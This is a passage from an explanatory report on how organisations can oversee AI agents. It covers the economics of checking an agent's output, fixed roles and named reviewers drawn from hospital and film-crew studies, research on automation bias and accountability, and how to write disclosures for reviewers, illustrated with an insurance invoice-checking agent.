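Here *p* is the chance that the agent is right, and *V* is how much better off the worker is if the task succeeds than if it fails. If she finds an error, she redoes the task at a cost of *C* and gets it right with probability *w*. For the first bit of checking, *d* is the rate at which effort uncovers errors, and *k* is the cost per unit of effort. The left side is therefore the expected benefit of starting to check. Later effort uncovers fewer errors in this model, so checking that isn't worthwhile at the start doesn't become worthwhile later.

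The employer's condition is similar, but the numbers differ because the employer usually has more at stake and bears only part of the worker's effort. In the paper's standard example, *V* is 14 for the worker and 26 for the employer, *w* is 0.75, *k* is 1, and the employer bears 30 per cent of the worker's costs. If redoing the task costs the worker 3 and *d* is 0.6, the benefit of checking depends on how often the agent is right.

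| Agent is right | Benefit to the worker (cost 1) | Benefit to the employer (cost 0.3) | Who gains from a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% of the time | 1.58 | 3.91 | Both |
| 90% of the time | 0.45 | 1.12 | Only the employer |
| 98% of the time | 0.09 | 0.22 | Neither |

If an agent is right 98 per cent of the time, skipping the check is reasonable for everyone. If it is right between about 78 and 97 per cent of the time, skipping the check is still reasonable for the worker, but the employer loses more than it gains. The worker's trust isn't the problem in that range, so the employer would have to make checking easier or reward it.

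If the agent is right less than 78 per cent of the time, skipping the check is a mistake even from the worker's point of view. She might still skip it if she believes the agent is right 98 per cent of the time, perhaps because its first few outputs were good. In this case, better information about the agent would help.

The reviewer's ability to find errors matters as much as the agent's accuracy. If the reviewer can't find any, *d* is zero and checking is never worthwhile, however much is at stake. The designer who kept reading without being able to pick out issues had a *d* close to zero. Asking her to read more carefully would help little, and her employer would do better to give the task to someone who could recognise label leakage.

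A more accurate agent can leave the employer worse off. Suppose a worker can do the task herself at a cost of 1 but can't spot the agent's errors. If the agent is right 65 per cent of the time, she does the work herself, because delegating would cost her 1.4 in extra failures. If its accuracy rises to 70 per cent, the extra failures would cost her only 0.7, so she delegates. The employer then saves 0.3 on her effort but loses 1.3 through failures she would have avoided.

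The paper also applies the model to a real clinician who diagnosed 38 patients from chest X-rays. Alone, the clinician got every finding right in 17 cases and took nearly three minutes per case. With AI, the clinician took about two minutes per case but got only 15 cases right, one more than the AI alone. The model implies that the clinician caught about 9 per cent of the AI's errors. This estimate depends on a single case, so it mainly shows how a hospital could calculate the figure from a larger sample.

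The developer with the refund code could reason the same way, but she doesn't know how often the agent gets such changes right or how many errors she would catch by reading. Still, with ten thousand payments at stake, even a small chance of finding an error can justify an hour's work. Recalculating last month's refunds would probably find more errors in that hour than reading the nine files.

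## Fixed roles and named reviewers

A short-lived agent isn't around long enough to earn trust, but a company can decide in advance who sets the agent's task, who checks its work and who answers for its mistakes. Hospitals have a similar problem, because the doctors and nurses on a shift may never have worked together.

### Strangers in an emergency department

In *Team Scaffolds*, Valentine and Edmondson (2015) studied a hospital emergency department before and after it reorganised its staff. In the old system, each patient's chart lay on a counter until a free nurse picked it up. The nurse then put it back for any free junior doctor, who put it back for any free senior doctor. The three had to coordinate the patient's care, but staff said they often didn't know who else was on a case or where to find them.

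The hospital then divided the department into four units called pods. Each had its own beds and computers, and usually three nurses, one or two junior doctors and a senior doctor. Staff joined a pod more or less at random for each shift. Because shifts were staggered, a pod's entire staff could change within five hours.

Valentine and Edmondson call this a team scaffold, a fixed structure that helps a changing group of people act like a team. It has three features:

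- A boundary shows who belongs to the group. Here it was a counter around the pod, so a nurse could look over and see whom she was working with, even if they introduced themselves only an hour later.
- A set of roles covers all the skills the task needs, and anyone with the right training can fill a role.
- Shared responsibility gives the group a whole task. The hospital assigned patients to the pods in turn, and each pod had to see its own patients through to discharge or admission.

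The study covered the six months before the change and the twelve months after it.

| Daily average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's time in the department | 8.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Patients | 251 | 321 |
| Doctors and nurses on duty | 75 | 81 |
| Colleagues each of them worked with | 17.1 | 12.8 |
| Patients shared with each colleague | 2.7 | 3.1 |

Patients spent about three hours less in the department, although each member of staff had more patients to treat. Valentine and Edmondson attribute 38 per cent of the improvement to staff having fewer colleagues to coordinate with. Their interviews suggest that clearer responsibility also helped. One senior doctor told them, "You cannot hide from the pod". Nurses felt more entitled to ask a doctor for an update.

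The pods probably weren't the only cause of the improvement. The hospital also standardised procedures such as blood tests and added computer alerts for patients who had stayed too long. It had previously performed far worse than similar hospitals, so it had more room to improve than most.

Quality of care, as measured by deaths and the treatment of heart attacks, did not change significantly. The pods made the work faster without apparent harm, but there is no evidence that staff caught more of one another's mistakes.

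The pods also had drawbacks. Staff joked about "Pod Wars", in which each pod tried to clear its patients fastest, and a nurse said people had become less willing to help a struggling pod. Senior doctors no longer saw how their peers handled difficult cases. In a quieter hospital, a whole pod might sit idle.

A company could easily copy the boundary and the roles for a group that includes AI agents. Shared responsibility is harder, because an agent loses nothing when the work goes wrong. If five people and three agents are jointly responsible for a queue of invoices, the people carry all the responsibility, and they need to know this. Otherwise they may check less, as some managers did when they believed an AI employee had written a document.

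### How film crews keep people in role

*Gaffers, Gofers, and Grips* (Bechky, 2006) argues that film crews can be stable even though they change with every production. The roles stay much the same from one film to the next, so a newly hired grip, who sets up the supports for cameras and lights, already knows roughly what to do.

The details of each role vary from set to set, and crew members teach them to one another through enthusiastic thanks, polite corrections and jokes. An assistant who moves a lamp without permission might hear a joke about wanting the lighting crew's job, and everyone within earshot learns that moving lamps is that crew's job.

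Of these three, only correction works in much the same way on an agent. If a reviewer tells a coding agent to leave the payment settings alone, it will usually comply for the rest of the session. The correction won't carry over to the next session unless someone adds it to the agent's standing instructions, whereas a grip corrected on one film will remember it on the next.

Thanking an agent can guide it for the rest of a session, even though thanks can't reward a session that is about to end. For example, the agent can learn from "thanks for asking before you changed that" to keep asking before it makes changes. A joke about an agent that oversteps its role may be most useful to the people who hear it, because they learn where the role ends.

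Companies can enforce an agent's role by making some actions impossible, an option film directors lack. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a website, run by its author, where agents can propose changes but cannot publish a page or write to the live database. Each proposal arrives in a fixed format that shows what would change, and a person decides whether to accept it.

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the harm it can do when nobody is watching, but it doesn't help reviewers spot errors, and a person who approves a bad proposal still publishes it. The limits also take up people's time, because someone has to carry out or approve whatever the agent can't do alone. The website is an example of good practice with current agents, but it doesn't measure how many errors such limits prevent.

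### Agreeing on roles with a machine

Film crews negotiate their roles as they work. In *Team structure and team building improve human-machine teaming with autonomous agents* (2019), Walliser and colleagues tested whether people do better if they agree on roles with a machine before they start. Shaw describes the two experiments in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (2022). In each, 60 participants played a naval game in which they worked with a partner to protect ships from missiles. Some worked with a person at the next computer, while others believed their partner was an autonomous agent.

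In one experiment, the researchers told some participants to treat the partner as a teammate and others to treat it as a tool they could direct or bypass. Those with a "teammate" reported more trust, cohesion and confidence, but didn't score better. With only 15 people in each combination of partner and description, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on scores.

In the other experiment, every participant had a teammate. Half warmed up by playing a version of Tetris with their partner, and the other half did a formal exercise in which they set goals and clarified who would do what. The formal exercise led to higher scores on all three of the game's measures, whether the partner was a person or a supposed agent. It also led to more trust.

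Shaw concludes that the exercise improved the social relationship between people and machines. A simpler explanation is that participants who had planned which missiles to shoot down wasted less time on missiles their partner was already dealing with. Playing Tetris together wouldn't help with that, even if it made them friendlier. The exercise also combined goals with roles, so we can't tell which mattered.

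Either way, the practical lesson for a company may be that calling an agent a teammate makes people like it more, while settling who does what helps them get the work done. But the game rewarded coordination and didn't test whether people noticed their partner's mistakes. Someone who has agreed that the agent will handle half the missiles might watch that half less closely.

Later research hasn't focused on this question. *Teamwork in human-machine teaming* (Funke, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) called the evidence on whether the lessons of human teamwork apply to machines "still nascent". *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies of people who work with AI and found that the studies examined performance and trust more often than how teams organise their work.

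### Two people at one screen

An obvious way to catch more of a machine's errors is to add a second person. *Automation*, Skitka's 1990s report for NASA, describes a test of this with 144 students, split into 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews. The crews flew a simulated aircraft while an automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and to points on a map.

The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers had told participants that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always right, so participants could have avoided every error by checking those instruments. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

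Two-person crews did no better than people working alone. If each member had noticed errors independently and spoken up, a crew would have followed fewer than two of the wrong instructions. An experiment of this size would probably have detected that difference.

The study's division of work may explain this result. Both members were responsible for monitoring, but only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. They saw the same advice on the same screen at the same moment. In the hospital pods, by contrast, nurses and doctors shared responsibility for a patient but had different jobs and saw different things.

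Errors did not fall significantly when crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, or when they learned in training that they must verify each one. Training about the specific mistakes people make with automated aids reduced the number of wrong instructions that crews followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after normal training. It had no effect on the events they missed, as the published version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), also reports.

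Mosier and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with pilots, published in 2001, and the pilots also relied too much on automation. According to Skitka, however, all the crews in that experiment had two members. The experiment therefore showed that two pilots still made errors, but it couldn't show whether a second pilot reduced them.

A second reviewer might add more by forming an opinion before seeing the machine's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some evidence on this from 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. People who saw its two most likely answers did much better than unaided people on the questions it got right, but no better on those it got wrong, where they adopted a wrong AI answer more than half the time.

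Other participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. They showed no sign of this overreliance but did only about as well as unaided people on both sets. Hiding the agent's answer therefore also deprives the reviewer of help when the agent is right. It makes most sense for a sample of the work, or for cases where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

The reviewer also needs to see more than the finished product. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, warns that reviewers may adopt an agent's framing of a problem instead of testing it. It cites an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback after seeing only its visible output. The agent never completed a full task, because the errors were in the code's logic and many different faults can produce the same output. Unlike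 the people in that experiment, the developer reviewing the refund code has the nine files.

### Answering for accuracy

A reviewer may check more carefully if she knows she will have to justify her decision. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students and a simulated aid in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer errors caused by relying on the aid.

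Experiments with other automated aids of the period had mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid to tell friends from enemies in a simulated combat task. Those whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but there was no such difference among students who were accountable for their performance.

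In contrast, *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a flight simulator. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's demand may add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of the experimental condition, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But feeling accountable may not have caused the better checking, since careful people may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

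Accountability can also make people rely too little on a partner. In another experiment that Shaw describes, 30 people each defended a no-fly zone with an autonomous partner. The person and the partner each had their own area, so the roles were clear. Participants began with $50 and stood to lose either $10 or $40 if they scored too low. Those with $40 at stake intervened more in their partner's area, but they didn't score significantly higher.

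Whether it made sense to intervene depended on how likely the partner was to succeed. Participants earned 30 points for destroying a dangerous enemy in the partner's area and 50 if the partner destroyed it, but lost 30 if it got through. If *q* is the chance that the partner succeeds, leaving the enemy alone earns 50*q* − 30(1 − *q*) points on average, which is more than 30 only if *q* is above 0.75. More enemies got through in the partner's area than in the participants' own, so some of the interventions were probably sensible, though others only gave people extra work.

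People who answer to someone else may also choose the decision that is easiest to defend instead of the best one. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, cites earlier accounting research in which anticipating a third party's preferences led to worse decisions. A clerk who expects blame for wrong payments but not for late ones has a reason to hold every invoice that looks slightly unusual. An employer who wants calibrated reliance should therefore count both kinds of mistake.

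A named reviewer also needs enough time and information to do the job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who has to approve 300 of an agent's proposals to freeze borrowers' accounts each day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 96 seconds for each. The book calls such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure without having had the power to prevent it. In the book's view, the lender is still responsible for the frozen accounts, although no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person who reviews its work.

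*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that scientists who use AI to help them review papers must understand each criticism and be able to defend it, whether or not AI helped to write it. By that standard, a reviewer named on an approval form can't really answer for the decision unless they can explain it.

The experiments on accountability here all used automation that was much older than today's agents and only gave advice or carried out one narrow function. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that researchers often assume findings about reviewing suggestions also apply to autonomous actions, but have rarely tested this assumption. A long piece of work by an agent may be harder to check than a gauge, so even a reviewer who feels fully accountable may miss more.

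### Roles for an agent that checks invoices

Some of these structures address overreliance, while others deal with unclear responsibility or limit the damage.

| Structure | What it may correct | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group with fixed roles and a whole task | Unclear responsibility | Idle staff, less help between groups | People, in one hospital |
| Agreeing on roles and goals before starting | Unclear responsibility | Time before the task | A game with a supposed autonomous agent |
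| A reviewer who doesn't see the machine's answer first | Overreliance | No help from the machine when it is right | A 2026 test with an AI model |
| A person who answers for accuracy | Overreliance and unclear responsibility | Possible underreliance | Mixed results with older automation |
| Limited permissions | The harm from overreliance | More work for people | Practice with current agents |

Suppose the insurance company uses an agent to check invoices from the garages that repair its customers' cars. The agent compares each invoice with the repair the company ordered and the record of finished work, then recommends whether to pay or hold the invoice. The company could assign the roles as follows.

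| Role | Who | What they do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the task | Accounts payable manager | Writes the rules for a match and decides which invoices the agent handles | Release payments |
| Compares the documents | The agent | Recommends paying or holding, and links to its evidence | Pay, change bank details or edit its own rules |
| Checks | Accounts clerk on duty | Compares risky invoices and a random sample with the original documents | See the agent's recommendation before recording a decision |
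| Approves | Finance manager | Releases or refuses payment | Change an invoice or the clerk's findings |
| Answers for errors | Accounts payable manager | Explains errors to the finance director, corrects the rules and suspends the agent if necessary | Pass this responsibility to the agent |

As in the hospital, the roles stay the same when the people change. If the usual clerk is ill, a rota shows who takes over, and the payment log records that person's name and the agent's session.

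The accounts payable manager has two roles because the person who answers for errors should be able to prevent them. She can change the rules, give the clerk more time or stop using the agent. The clerk answers only for carrying out the checks they record. The manager also counts correct invoices that the clerk rejected, to discourage the clerk from rejecting everything.

The finance manager should do more than recheck the clerk's documents, because a second person at the same screen did not help in Skitka's experiment. She could call any garage whose bank details have changed, using a number already on file, and compare the day's total with a normal day's. These checks can reveal a fraud even when every document matches.

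The clerk's time is limited, so it matters which invoices the clerk checks. Suppose the agent recommends paying 300 invoices a day and is wrong about six of them. In six hours, the clerk can spend 72 seconds on each of the 300 or six minutes on each of 60. Assume the clerk notices 20 per cent of errors in a quick check and 75 per cent in a careful one.

| How the clerk spends six hours | Wrong payments stopped per day |
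|---|---|
| Quick check of all 300 invoices | 1.2 |
| Careful check of 60 invoices chosen at random | 0.9 |
| Careful check of the 40 riskiest and 20 others at random, if four of the six errors are among the riskiest | 3.1 |

Careful checking is better than skimming here only because the company knows which invoices are risky. Its list might include invoices that are above $5,000, come from new garages or have changed bank details. The random sample shows whether the list works. Over 20 working days, the clerk would check 400 invoices that aren't on the list and find about two errors if it works as assumed, but about six if errors are spread evenly. If the clerk found six, the company would have reason to rewrite the list.

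Suppose a garage sends the same $8,400 bill twice under different invoice numbers, and the agent recommends paying both. The second bill is on the risky list because of its size. If the clerk finds the earlier one, the finance manager refuses payment. The accounts payable manager then adds a rule that compares number plates and repair dates, and has someone search past payments for other duplicates.

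If the company pays twice, the accounts payable manager has to explain the loss to the finance director and find out where the mistake happened. If her rules never mentioned duplicates, she has to correct them. If the agent ignored a rule, she has to test it on similar invoices and restrict its work until it passes. If the clerk recorded a check without doing it, the clerk has to explain why. But if the clerk had only 72 seconds for the invoice, whoever planned the work is at fault.

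This arrangement still lets about three wrong payments through each day. Carefully checking all 300 invoices would take 30 hours instead of six and stop 4.5 of the six errors, 1.4 more than this arrangement does. At $30 an hour, the extra checking would cost $720 a day, so it would be worthwhile only if the average wrong payment cost the company more than about $500 after it had recovered what it could. The cheaper arrangement is easier to justify because the errors outside the risky list are mostly on smaller bills.

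## What people are told before the first task

An accounts clerk who checks an agent's work on repair invoices needs to know where the agent tends to go wrong, and the company can explain this before the first invoice arrives. Researchers have tested many such disclosures, mostly on systems far simpler than today's agents. The most promising kind is a short description of specific failures and what to do about them. Other kinds often lead people to accept more or less of a system's output overall, whether it is right or wrong.

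People's reported trust is a poor guide to whether a disclosure works. In two of the experiments below, a disclosure changed people's decisions but not their ratings of how trustworthy the system was. A better test is how the disclosure changes overreliance and underreliance.

### Disclosures that reassure

In Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues' *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), students in three studies looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one. Explaining why the aid might err raised their trust in it and reliance on it, even when neither was warranted.

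Students might be told that the aid looks for human shapes and can mistake a tree's shadow for a soldier. This explanation makes the errors seem understandable, but it helps with a particular slide only if the student can see whether there is such a shadow. Otherwise, it is little more than an excuse for the aid.

Feedback on results seems more likely to improve reliance. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) summarises research in which participants received continuous feedback on how an aid's performance compared with their own. They stopped rejecting an aid that was better than they were, even without seeing its individual decisions. This corrected underreliance, but knowing that an aid is usually better doesn't help people recognise when it is wrong.

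The invoice clerk could get both kinds of information by practising on old invoices and seeing the correct answer after each one. The company would have to choose these invoices deliberately. If the agent is wrong about 2 per cent of invoices, there is a 67 per cent chance that it made no mistakes on 20 chosen at random, and the clerk would then learn from the practice to accept everything.

The way a company introduces an agent can also change people's opinion of it, even when the introduction contains no information about its accuracy. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) had 260 people work with a conversational agent that was secretly operated by a person. Each participant read a comparison of the agent to, for example, a toddler, a teenager or an experienced butler. The operators didn't know which comparison a participant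 had read, and they performed equally well across all of them.

Participants rated the agent more highly after using it if it had been described with a metaphor that suggested low competence, probably because it exceeded their expectations. In a separate study, people who hadn't yet used an agent were more attracted to one whose metaphor suggested competence and warmth. A vendor therefore has a reason to advertise the agent as an expert, while a manager who wants staff to keep using it has a reason to call it a trainee. Neither description helps people find errors, and the first study doesn't show whether a modest introduction makes them check more, because it measured their intention to use the agent and desire to cooperate with it.

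*The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009) measured whether people followed advice. Its 115 participants searched simulated radar images for hidden military targets, most of them with an imperfect aid. The experimenter presented the aid as either an expert or a novice, and it displayed its confidence in each answer as 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

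Both the label and the displayed confidence influenced whether people followed the advice, particularly when the radar image was poor. People reported more targets that weren't there when the aid was called an "expert" or showed more confidence. They also trusted it inappropriately when its confidence was low, which Spain attributes to reading the percentages loosely instead of working out what they implied. A clerk with a barely legible scan is in a similar position, and may rely more on the agent's title because the document gives so little help.

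### Disclosures that are too general

A warning that AI can make mistakes applies equally to every agent and every invoice, so it doesn't help the clerk decide which invoices to check. General warnings did little for the students with the robot dog or the crews in the simulated cockpit, but training about specific mistakes helped the crews somewhat.

An overall accuracy figure is more informative but has a similar weakness. In the earlier example, the invoice agent recommended paying 300 invoices each day and was wrong about six, four of which were among the 40 riskiest. A disclosure could truthfully give its accuracy as 98 per cent, which would suggest that checking is hardly worthwhile. But the agent is wrong on 10 per cent of the risky invoices and 0.8 per cent of the others. A clerk who notices three-quarters of errors in a careful check would find about one error for every 13 risky invoices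 checked, compared with about one for every 170 of the others.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested descriptions of where an AI system fails. They recruited 225 people for three tasks. In each task, 25 people worked without AI, 25 saw the AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers plus a note whenever an item belonged to a group the AI handled badly. They might read, for example, that the AI was only 20 per cent accurate on this type of item, or that it confused two classes 80 per cent of the time.

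Each person classified 30 items. The researchers had told everyone who used the simulated AI that it was 90 per cent accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30. It got 19 of the 20 ordinary items right, but only two of five in one difficult group and one of five in the other.

| Task | Where the AI often failed | Effect of the notes on those items |
|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words, reviews with more than three exclamation marks | No significant gain |
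| Classify satellite images | Clouds and glaciers, meadows and golf courses | No significant gain |
| Identify birds | Two kinds of wren, two kinds of woodpecker | Significant gain on woodpeckers |

A good description helped people who used the AI to identify woodpeckers. Those who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people without AI, because they followed its wrong advice. Those who also saw the notes did significantly better than those who saw only the answers, because the notes gave them a reason to look and they could tell the birds apart when they did.

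People in the hotel task could have used the notes to do better than the AI, but they don't seem to have worked out how. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20 per cent of the time, the opposite answer is right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on both difficult groups and accepted the rest would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right. The AI alone got 22, and participants averaged fewer than that. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the notes weren't actionable enough, and that people didn't know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

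The evidence that descriptions help is modest. Across all 30 items, people who had the AI and the notes were significantly more accurate than people without AI in the hotel and bird tasks. They weren't significantly more accurate than people who had the AI without notes, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups of 25. The notes made no significant difference to how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

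People also needed time to learn to use the notes. In the hotel task, accuracy among those who had them rose by about 0.6 percentage points with each review, or 18 points over the whole session. A single task with an agent is too short for this, but a clerk who sees many sessions with the same configuration can keep getting better at using the same description.

Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be actionable, simple and limited to failures that are common or serious. They also recommend a new description whenever the model changes. Fixing a known failure would be better than describing it, but retraining a model can be slow and can cause new failures elsewhere.

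### Disclosures that cast doubt on everything

A system can also express doubt about individual answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four right and four wrong. For some participants, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so right answers were as likely to have one as wrong answers.

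The table converts their estimates into overreliance and underreliance.

| Answers people saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges in any answer | 67% | 12% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 56% | 8% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 48% | 11% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 67% | 5% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 52% | 17% |

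People who saw first-person hedges answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly, significantly more than the 64 per cent for those who saw no hedges. Those who saw impersonal hedges got 68 per cent, which was not significantly better than with no hedges. People without any AI did best, at 74 per cent, which isn't surprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

A random hedge doesn't indicate whether an answer is right, but it can still prompt people to check. In the first-person group, people did their own internet search for 34 per cent of hedged answers and 23 per cent of the others. This group also accepted fewer unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw a hedge. The hedges may have made people more careful with the system as a whole, though this comparison comes from an exploratory analysis.

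The value of this general caution depends on how often the system is right. In the first-person group, a hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 percentage points and of right answers by 3.0. If these effects held for more accurate systems, first-person hedges placed at random would increase the share of correct decisions only when the system was right less than about 74 per cent of the time. For impersonal hedges, the limit would be about 57 per cent.

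If an agent is 98 per cent accurate, hedging 1,000 of its answers would lead people to reject about 29 more right answers and fewer than two more wrong ones. That could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 17 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. But a company with an agent this accurate would do better to hedge only the answers most likely to be wrong.

The exact wording matters too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer to a trivia question after different opening phrases. They relied on it 4 per cent of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent after "I am certain it's". The percentages for individual phrases are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses to each, so small differences between phrases mean little. The large differences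 show that a vendor can greatly change how much people rely on a model just by changing how its answers are worded.

Stated uncertainty helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it matches the real risk of error. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability a model assigned to its answer with what users inferred from its explanation. The 301 participants each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and saw the explanation but not the probability.

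Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model assigned a higher probability to the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People rated the right one higher only 59 to 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The models' probabilities contained useful information about their errors that their explanations didn't convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

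Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's probability. They had collected people's reactions to explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, and kept only the reactions where the wording suited the probability. In this subset, people's ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. But no one in the experiment saw a complete set of matched explanations.

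Better judgement of the model's answers did not improve participants' final answers on the multiple-choice questions. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions. The invoice clerk has an easier job here, because the clerk can hold a doubtful invoice without knowing the correct amount.

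The problem persists in newer models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested current models on a range of tasks and found that their confidence was higher than their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. An agent's stated confidence could therefore be most misleading on unusual invoices, where the clerk most needs a warning. Failure rates from the company's own tests are a safer basis for a disclosure.

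Showing evidence may work better than describing confidence. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, a 2025 experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Sources let people check the answer, and an inconsistency is evidence that something is wrong. For invoices, a link to the original order could serve the same purpose as a source, but only if the clerk opens it.

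Researchers are still studying such signals in chatbots. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) evaluates indicators of whether an answer is factual, and *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) examines how people respond to refusals. With an agent, a reviewer has to judge finished work in which one wrong step may be hidden among many right ones. The closest test on an agent was He and colleagues' experiment with good and flawed plans. But a plan describes what an agent intends to do, not where it usually fails, so the experiment doesn't show whether describing the agent's failures would have helped.

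### Disclosures that people skip

Kim and colleagues put uncertainty into the answers themselves partly because users may overlook introductory disclosures. Putting the information next to each item also has a drawback, since people start to ignore messages they see all the time, as Anthropic's testers did with permission requests.

A company can instead change the order of work so that people have to think before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 participants, who changed ingredients to make meals healthier with help from a simulated AI. In one version, participants made their own choice first and could revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the others, they had to wait for the suggestion or click to request it.

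These designs reduced overreliance significantly more than showing an explanation with the suggestion. But people least liked the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more, so the designs may be least useful for the colleagues most inclined to skim.

Software can require people to choose before they see the machine's answer, so this method doesn't depend on whether they read or remember a warning. It also lets them use the machine's answer afterwards, which hiding it altogether would not. But choosing first takes more time, and someone who doesn't know how to do the task may enter anything just to see the suggestion. The method therefore suits risky invoices better than all 300.

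Another way to get people's attention is to adapt explanations to their state of mind. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) proposes a system for settings such as emergency response that would estimate a person's workload, stress and emotion from brain and heart measurements and eye tracking. A model would combine these estimates with the AI's performance and the situation to estimate the person's trust. The system would then adjust the timing, detail, content and form of its explanations. For example, an overloaded operator would get a one-line summary, and someone confused by the system's behaviour would get a reason for it.

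The proposal is an untested conceptual framework. Its aim is sensible, since an operator in an emergency has no time to ask for a better explanation. But the sensors would have to distinguish stress caused by the AI from stress caused by the fire. An estimate of trust also doesn't show whether the trust is deserved.

One particularly risky rule in the proposal is that when the AI performs badly, the system should give corrective, fallback or reassuring explanations to recover trust, and emphasise its competence with signs of confidence. If the AI really is performing badly, the operator should trust it less, but a reassuring explanation could make them rely on it more, as the explanation of errors did for the students looking for soldiers. The proposal also aims to align trust with the system's abilities, so a better rule would be to tell the operator which outputs to stop using. A test should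 compare adaptive explanations with fixed ones, and count the right and wrong outputs that operators accept as well as measuring how much they trust the system.

### A disclosure for the invoice agent

Suppose the insurance company has tested its invoice agent on 800 old invoices with known answers, half of them risky. It could give the clerk this 83-word note. The figures and the name are invented.

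> This agent recommends whether to pay or hold repair invoices, but it cannot pay them. Version 4.1 was wrong on 40 of 400 risky test invoices and 3 of 400 others. Risky invoices are those that are over $5,000, come from a new garage or have changed bank details. The agent's most common mistake is accepting a part that sounds like the one ordered, so reviewers should compare part numbers. They should record their own decision before opening the recommendation, and hold the invoice if the documents don't settle whether to pay it. Errors should be reported to Ana Ruiz, accounts payable manager.

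| Part of the note | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| What the agent does and can't do | People who agreed on roles with a supposed autonomous partner did better in a naval game. A plain description also avoids a flattering title, which can make people follow advice more readily. |
| Two failure rates for one version | A single accuracy figure would hide that risky invoices go wrong about 13 times as often. The version number matters because an old record may not apply to a new model. |
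| The most common mistake and how to find it | Notes about specific failures helped people identify woodpeckers, where they could act on them. The notes in the hotel task didn't tell people what to do. |
| Decide first, and hold if in doubt | Deciding first reduced overreliance in the experiment with meals. Holding an invoice doesn't require the clerk to know the right answer. |
| A named person | The clerk needs someone who can correct the agent's rules. No experiment here tested this line as part of a disclosure. |

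The note leaves out a general warning, the agent's own confidence and any explanation of errors that doesn't help the clerk, such as how language models represent words. The instruction "compare part numbers" is more likely than such an explanation to stop a wrong payment. If ordinary software can compare the part numbers, the company should use it and use that line of the note to warn about another kind of failure.

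Knowing the low failure rate for ordinary invoices could make the clerk careless with the random sample. But without that figure, the clerk might assume that one in ten of all invoices is wrong and hold too many. To keep the clerk careful, the company could add a few old invoices with known errors to the sample and tell the clerk that it does so.

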